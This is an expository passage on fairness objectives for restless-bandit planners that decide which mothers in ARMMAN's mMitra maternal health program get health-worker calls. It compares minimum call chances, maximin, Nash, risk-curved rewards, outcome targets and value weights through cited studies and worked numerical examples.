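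Because the reward is a line of code, other people can at least inspect it. Before using a new one, ARMMAN could convert it into value weights, so that staff would see "21 to 1" next to the word "slightly". It could also show health workers and some of the mothers which groups would lose calls, and record who made each request and when to review it. These steps would give people specific weights and effects to dispute, though they would not show whether a weight is right.

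## Do fairness objectives solve the problem?

A fairness objective keeps the reward at 1 for every listener, but changes how the planner combines the rewards or limits how much the planner may neglect anyone. Such objectives can stop the planner from ignoring a person or a group indefinitely. But they do not favor women at high risk unless someone adds that preference, and some can move calls away from those women.

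### A guaranteed chance of a call

The simplest safeguard is a minimum chance of being called. The method in *Planning to Fairly Allocate* gives woman $i$ a probability $p_i$ of a call each week, and chooses the probabilities that maximize total expected reward within limits:

$$\ell \le p_i \le u, \qquad \sum_i p_i = K$$

To do this, the planner has to know how often she would listen in the long run at each value of $p$. Let $q_s(p)$ be her chance of listening next week if she is in state $s$ now and gets a call with probability $p$. Then her long-run share of weeks spent listening is

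$$q_s(p) = (1-p)\,P(s,0,1) + p\,P(s,1,1), \qquad f(p) = \frac{q_0(p)}{1-q_1(p)+q_0(p)}$$

If a call has the same uplift $d$ in both states and her habits have persistence $r$, this simplifies to $f(p) = f(0) + dp/(1-r)$. With an uplift of 0.20 and a persistence of 0.5, each percentage-point increase in $p$ raises listening by 0.4 percentage points.

Guaranteeing every woman a minimum weekly chance of a call shuts nobody out, but most women would notice no difference, because the minimum can't be higher than the number of weekly calls divided by the number of women. With 71 calls a week for the 2,127 women in Jain and colleagues' records, the highest possible minimum is 3.3 percent. A woman at that minimum would listen in about 1.3 percent more weeks than with no calls, and she would have a 71 percent chance of getting no call in ten weeks. With 1,000 calls a week for 200,000 women, the highest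 possible minimum is 0.5 percent, and fewer than one woman in four would get a call within a year.

A minimum also reduces listening when the uplift estimates are good. Suppose there are 100 calls for 1,000 women, half of whom have an uplift of 0.30 and half 0.10. Without a minimum, all the calls go to the responsive half and produce 30 extra listeners the next week. A minimum of 5 percent lowers this to 25, and a minimum of 10 percent, which uses up all the calls, lowers it to 20.

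Some programs might prefer to promise each woman a call at least once every set number of weeks. This is harder to combine with the Whittle index, which is calculated separately for each woman. The system would have to record how long each woman had waited, and too many deadlines could fall in the same week.

Zamir and Hou (2026), in *Restless Bandits with Individual Penalty Constraints*, avoid the deadlines by guaranteeing a long-run average. Each person $i$ generates a penalty $g_{i,t}$ in each period, and the planner must satisfy

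$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t g_{i,t}\right] \le \frac{B_i}{1-\gamma}$$

If the penalty is 1 in every week without a call and $B_i$ is 0.98, she must get a call in at least 2 percent of weeks, with later weeks discounted. The penalty could also be 1 in every week she doesn't listen, which would guarantee a minimum amount of listening if the program had enough calls to achieve it.

They derive a new index that accounts for this guarantee and depends only on the person's own transition probabilities and limit. They prove that as the numbers of people and interventions grow together, the index policy reaches the highest possible total reward and meets every guarantee. The proof assumes, among other things, that the system settles into a single steady state.

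Zamir and Hou simulated wireless devices sharing a channel, not patients. Their new index came very close to the theoretical maximum. It violated the guarantees slightly, and the violations shrank as the system grew. *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* had reported that its constraints reduced solution quality only slightly, but its earlier method achieved a lower total in Zamir and Hou's comparison.

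### Raising the worst-off group

Instead of equal access, *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* pursues equal outcomes between groups that the program defines in advance. The planner divides the weekly budget $B$ among the groups, giving $b_g$ calls to group $g$, and $V_g(b_g)$ is the total reward that group can then expect. The paper studies two objectives:

$$\text{maximin:}\ \max_{b}\ \min_g \frac{V_g(b_g)}{n_g} \qquad\qquad \text{Nash:}\ \max_{b}\ \prod_g V_g(b_g)$$

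where $n_g$ is the number of people in the group. Maximin is the egalitarian rule applied to group averages. The Social Choice Language Model used both rules to pick among finished rewards, but here they decide the allocation itself.

The paper illustrates the difference with two groups and two units of budget. The first group's total is $2b+1$ and the second's is $4(b+1)$.

| Objective | Units to first group | Units to second group | Totals | Sum |
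|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 0 | 2 | 1 and 12 | 13 |
| Nash | 1 | 1 | 3 and 8 | 11 |
| Maximin | 2 | 0 | 5 and 4 | 9 |

For maximin, the algorithm assigns the budgeted calls one at a time, each to the group with the lowest predicted average. For Nash, it gives each call to the group whose total would rise by the largest percentage. Within each group, it still uses the ordinary Whittle index to choose who gets the calls. A group can therefore receive its fair share while some of its members never get a call from a health worker.

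Each objective has a known weakness. If the worst-off group barely responds, maximin keeps giving it calls that achieve almost nothing. Nash favors small groups, because the same number of extra listeners is a larger percentage of a small total. The researchers correct for this bias by copying members of the smaller groups until all groups are the same size, dividing the budget, and then scaling each group's share back to its real size.

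### What equity cost in simulation

The researchers tested the objectives in three simulated programs, each lasting 20 rounds and repeated 25 times. They measured inequality between the groups' average outcomes with the Gini index, which is 0 when the averages are equal and approaches 1 as they diverge. The table compares the fairness objectives with the ordinary Whittle policy.

| Simulated program | People | Interventions per round | Reduction in inequality | Loss of total reward |
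|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five invented groups | 100 | 20 | 20-fold with maximin, 10-fold with corrected Nash | Almost none |
| Maternal health messages | 200 | 60 | 2- to 4-fold | At most 15% |
| Diabetes care | 300 | 75 | 1.5- and 2.5-fold with maximin in two settings | Almost none in those settings |

When the budget for the five invented groups rose from 20 to 33, maximin lost more of the total because it gave the extra interventions to two groups that hardly responded. The corrected Nash objective kept balancing the three groups that did respond. The uncorrected version gave far too many interventions to a group of only five people.

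These results show that a planner can improve equity with little loss of total reward, but the conditions were favorable. In the experiments in the table, the planner knew the true transition probabilities and could help 20 to 30 percent of people each round, compared with about 3 percent in mMitra. The groups in the maternal health simulation differed in how likely they were to respond to an intervention, not in medical or social risk. So the simulation shows that a planner can narrow the gap between responsive and unresponsive listeners, which is a different aim from favoring women with high risk scores.

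The diabetes program comes closest to what ARMMAN would want. Its groups were defined by age and sex, and in one setting the reward depended only on whether a patient's blood sugar was in the healthy range. In that setting, equal rewards across groups meant equal results on a health measure. mMitra has no weekly health measure to use as a reward.

### Rewards that penalize bad states

Another approach curves the reward so that an improvement counts for more when a person is doing badly. Mate, Perrault and Tambe (2021), in *Risk-Aware Interventions in Public Health*, applied it to tuberculosis patients, who have to take medicine every day for six months. A health worker learns whether a patient is taking it only by getting in touch, so the planner tracks the probability $b$ that the patient is. Earlier work used $b$ itself as the reward. To keep the planner from abandoning patients, the researchers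 used

$$\rho(b) = -e^{20(1-b)}$$

This curve is so steep near zero that raising one patient's probability from 5 to 15 percent is worth about 8,100 times as much as raising another's from 50 to 60 percent. The planner therefore comes close to helping the worst-off patients first.

One simulation used adherence records from Mumbai to model 100 patients and 20 calls a day. Under the ordinary reward, an average of 9.1 patients took their medicine on fewer than 5 percent of days. The curved reward cut this to 4.6, nearly as low as the 4.1 that would remain if health workers called everyone every day. Some patients who had been very likely to take their medicine became less likely to under the curved reward, because they got fewer calls.

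The opposite curve, $e^{20b}$, suits a program that values only near-complete treatment. In a separate simulation, it raised the number of patients who took their medicine on more than 90 percent of days from 0.6 to 20. But the calls' benefit to average adherence was only 64 percent of what the ordinary policy achieved. The choice of curve is therefore a strong value judgment. (The paper calls the first curve "risk-seeking", although economists would normally call a preference of that shape risk-averse.)

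In Mate and colleagues' paper, "risk" means the risk that a patient stops taking medicine, not the risk of complications, so a woman with a risk score of 3 who listens every week would get no extra priority.

The method would also have no effect in mMitra's present model. The model records whether each woman listened, so her state is always 0 or 1. With two states, curving the reward multiplies every woman's index by the same number, so the call list stays the same. A curved reward could change the list only if the state were a finer measure, such as the share of recent weeks in which each woman listened.

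### Equal listening, unequal health

Suppose that high-risk women already listen more than low-risk women, perhaps because they worry more about their pregnancies. In this example, 597 high-risk women listen in 50 percent of weeks without calls, and 1,530 low-risk women listen in 40 percent. The group sizes come from Jain and colleagues' records. There are 71 calls a week, and in both groups a call has an uplift of 0.20 and the persistence is 0.5. Suppose also that a week of listening does twice as much good for a high-risk woman. The table gives the long-run results, counting a week of listening by a low-risk woman as one unit of health gain.

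| Rule | Weekly calls to high-risk women | High-risk listening | Low-risk listening | Weekly health gain from calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default policy | 20 | 51.3% | 41.3% | 36 |
| Maximin | 0 | 50.0% | 41.9% | 28 |
| Value weight of 2 | 71 | 54.8% | 40.0% | 57 |

The default policy treats the groups alike, so high-risk women get calls in proportion to their numbers. Under maximin, all 71 calls go to low-risk women because they listen less. Those calls raise their listening by only about 2 percentage points, so they remain the group that listens less and high-risk women get no calls. All three rules produce the same amount of extra listening, but maximin improves health the least.

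Under the Nash objective, who gets the calls depends on a technical detail, the correction for group size. Without it, every call goes to the high-risk women, but only because there are fewer of them. With it, every call goes to the low-risk women.

If high-risk women listened less, maximin would instead send them the calls, as ARMMAN wants. But the published analyses of mMitra don't compare listening by risk score, so we don't know which case applies. Who gets the calls could also depend on whether the planner compares all enrolled women or only those eligible for a call, since frequent listeners are not eligible.

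Even if all the women listened equally, their health would remain unequal. In the earlier example, regular listening by everyone lowers the complication rates only from 20 and 10 percent to 18 and 9 percent. A planner who applied maximin to complications would always call the high-risk women, because their rate would stay above the low-risk women's no matter how many calls they received. That would correct the mistake in the example, but the planner would still call them even if the messages hardly helped them and helped low-risk women a great deal. Choosing well between the groups still requires an estimate of how much a week of listening improves health in each, which is also the factual part of a value weight.

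Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, prove a result that helps explain the limitation. They consider fairness measures $\rho$ that never fall when someone gains, favor more equal outcomes, equal $c$ when everyone gets $c$, and stay the same when people swap outcomes. Maximin qualifies, and so does a normalized form of the Nash objective. For people who are identical in the model, the planner can take any policy and randomly reassign the roles in it, so that everyone expects the average outcome $\bar{v}$. This cannot reduce fairness:

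$$\rho(\bar{v},\dots,\bar{v}) = \bar{v} \ge \rho(v_1,\dots,v_N)$$

The fairest policy is therefore one that maximizes the ordinary average while treating identical people alike. In mMitra's model, women who differ only in risk score are identical. For a population of such women, the fairest policy under every measure in this class is the default policy with ties broken at random. Sorting the women into risk groups doesn't help by itself, because maximin and the corrected Nash objective also treat the group labels as interchangeable.

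### A target for one group

A program can favor a particular group by setting a target for it. Sharma and Meshram (2026), in *Outcome-Fair Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Stochastic Deadline Scheduling*, distinguish between *input fairness*, which guarantees a group a share of the service, and *outcome fairness*, which guarantees it a rate of success. For example, reserving 40 calls for high-risk women is an input guarantee, while requiring that they listen in at least 53 percent of weeks is an outcome guarantee. Singh and colleagues' proposal is closer to input fairness. They add a penalty to the index optimization when the mix of women selected differs from the population. If high-risk women are 28 percent of the population, the penalty pushes their share of the calls toward 28 percent. Jain and colleagues object to this kind of equal priority.

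To meet an outcome target, Sharma and Meshram add a bonus to the index of everyone in the group and adjust it after each period:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\{0,\ \lambda_t + \alpha(\eta A_t - C_t)\}$$

In the simulation of an electric vehicle charging station, $A_t$ is the number of the group's vehicles that arrive, $C_t$ is the number fully charged in time, $\eta$ is the target rate and $\alpha$ controls how fast the bonus adjusts. The bonus grows while the group is below its target and shrinks while it is above. Vehicles that can no longer finish charging in time get no bonus.

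One group of drivers needed long charges and had little time. Reserving 30 percent of the chargers for them, equal to their share of arrivals, still gave them a lower completion rate than the outcome target did. The outcome target reduced the station's profit somewhat until there were enough chargers.

For mMitra, $A_t$ could be the number of high-risk women and $C_t$ the number of them who listened that week. In the example above, meeting a target of 53 percent for high-risk women would take about 45 of the 71 calls. Staff can check a target like this directly, and the bonus adjusts to what the women do, so it can correct for a poor prediction of the group's average response. But somebody has to choose the target, and the target still measures listening. A target of 60 percent would be impossible to reach in the example, so the bonus would keep growing until high-risk women got every call,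 including those whom a call would hardly affect.

### Adding value weights to a fairness objective

Combining the two approaches by multiplying high-risk women's rewards by a value weight before applying maximin can take calls away from the women the program intends to prioritize. Suppose high-risk women listen in 30 percent of weeks and low-risk women in 40 percent. Ordinary maximin sends the calls to the high-risk group because its average reward is lower. With a value weight of 2, the high-risk group's average reward becomes 0.60, which is higher than the low-risk group's 0.40, so the high-risk group loses all its calls.

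Under the Nash objective, the same multiplication doesn't change which allocation is best. For example, doubling one group's total doubles the product for every possible allocation.

Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026), in *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, study a family of objectives that puts the weights in a more useful place. Person $i$ gains $\mu_i$ on average from receiving a resource and nothing otherwise, and receives it with probability $p_i$. The planner maximizes

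$$\left(\sum_i w_i (\mu_i p_i)^q\right)^{1/q}$$

At $q=1$, this is the weighted sum. As $q$ approaches 0, it becomes the product of the terms $(\mu_i p_i)^{w_i}$, where the weight is an exponent and affects the result. As $q$ approaches minus infinity, only the smallest $\mu_i p_i$ matters and the weights have no effect. The table shows how three equally weighted women would share one call.

| Benefit of a call | Chance under largest sum | Chance under largest product | Chance under maximin |
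|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 100% | 33% | 18% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 33% | 27% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 33% | 55% |

If the third woman's weight is twice that of the others, the product rule gives her the call half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The other two columns don't change. The product rule depends only on the weights, not on the size of the benefit, so it is attractive when the benefit is hard to estimate. But this assumes that a woman who gets no call gains nothing. Women in mMitra often listen without a call, so the rule would also depend on how much each woman already listens and on her uplift.

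Pardeshi and colleagues also prove that a planner can learn how much each person benefits while allocating resources. The welfare lost because the planner doesn't know the benefits in advance grows roughly as $n + \sqrt{nkT}$ over $T$ rounds with $n$ people and $k$ resources, so the average loss per round shrinks toward zero. Each person's average benefit stays fixed in this model, whereas in a restless bandit it changes with the person's state. They suggest that an extension to restless bandits may be possible.

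### When the uplift estimates are wrong

A minimum chance of a call is most useful where reweighting is least effective. In the earlier cluster where the system estimates high-risk women's uplift at 0.12 instead of 0.30, their index is 0.20. A correct value weight of 2 raises it only to 0.39, still below the 0.49 of a low-risk woman whose uplift of 0.30 is estimated accurately. The high-risk women's true weighted index is 0.98, so they should come first, but they get no calls if enough low-risk women rank ahead of them.

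If there are 300 of these women and each has at least a 2 percent chance of a call every week, they receive about 60 calls in ten weeks. Those calls are enough to estimate their listening after a call with a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which is small compared with the 18-point error in the uplift. The system could then correct the estimate, and the value weight would put these women near the top of the list. Neither change can replace the other, because the minimum chance provides the evidence and the weight accounts for how much the result matters.

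Maximin over groups offers less protection against this error. The call records show which group listens least, so a mistaken uplift estimate often doesn't change how maximin divides the calls between groups. But maximin uses the estimated index within each group, so the misjudged cluster would stay at the bottom of the high-risk list.

In *Group Fairness in Predict-Then-Optimize Settings for Restless Bandits*, Verma, Zhao and colleagues (2024) include the fairness objective when training the prediction model. They report much better equity with little loss of total reward on synthetic and real data. But training can't supply evidence about women nobody has called, so a program would still need to make some calls that don't depend on the index.

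Setting aside such calls loses the least listening when the predictions are poor. In two of mMitra's early tests, the top of the ranking was hardly better than chance, so replacing some of those calls with random ones would have lost very little listening. The loss grows as the predictions improve, and ARMMAN could lower the minimum accordingly.

Combining value weights with random calls makes most sense when a program has decided that some people's outcomes matter more but doubts its estimates of who responds. ARMMAN could allocate 57 of its 71 weekly calls by uplift multiplied by a value weight, and draw the other 14 at random from the 597 high-risk women. Each of these women would then have at least a 2.3 percent chance of a call every week, or about one in five over ten weeks. If ARMMAN could not agree on a weight, the random calls would still keep these women from being ignored because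 of a bad estimate. If it trusted both the weight and the estimates, it could allocate all 71 calls by weighted uplift, unless it also thought that every woman was owed some chance of a call, even if she was unlikely to respond.
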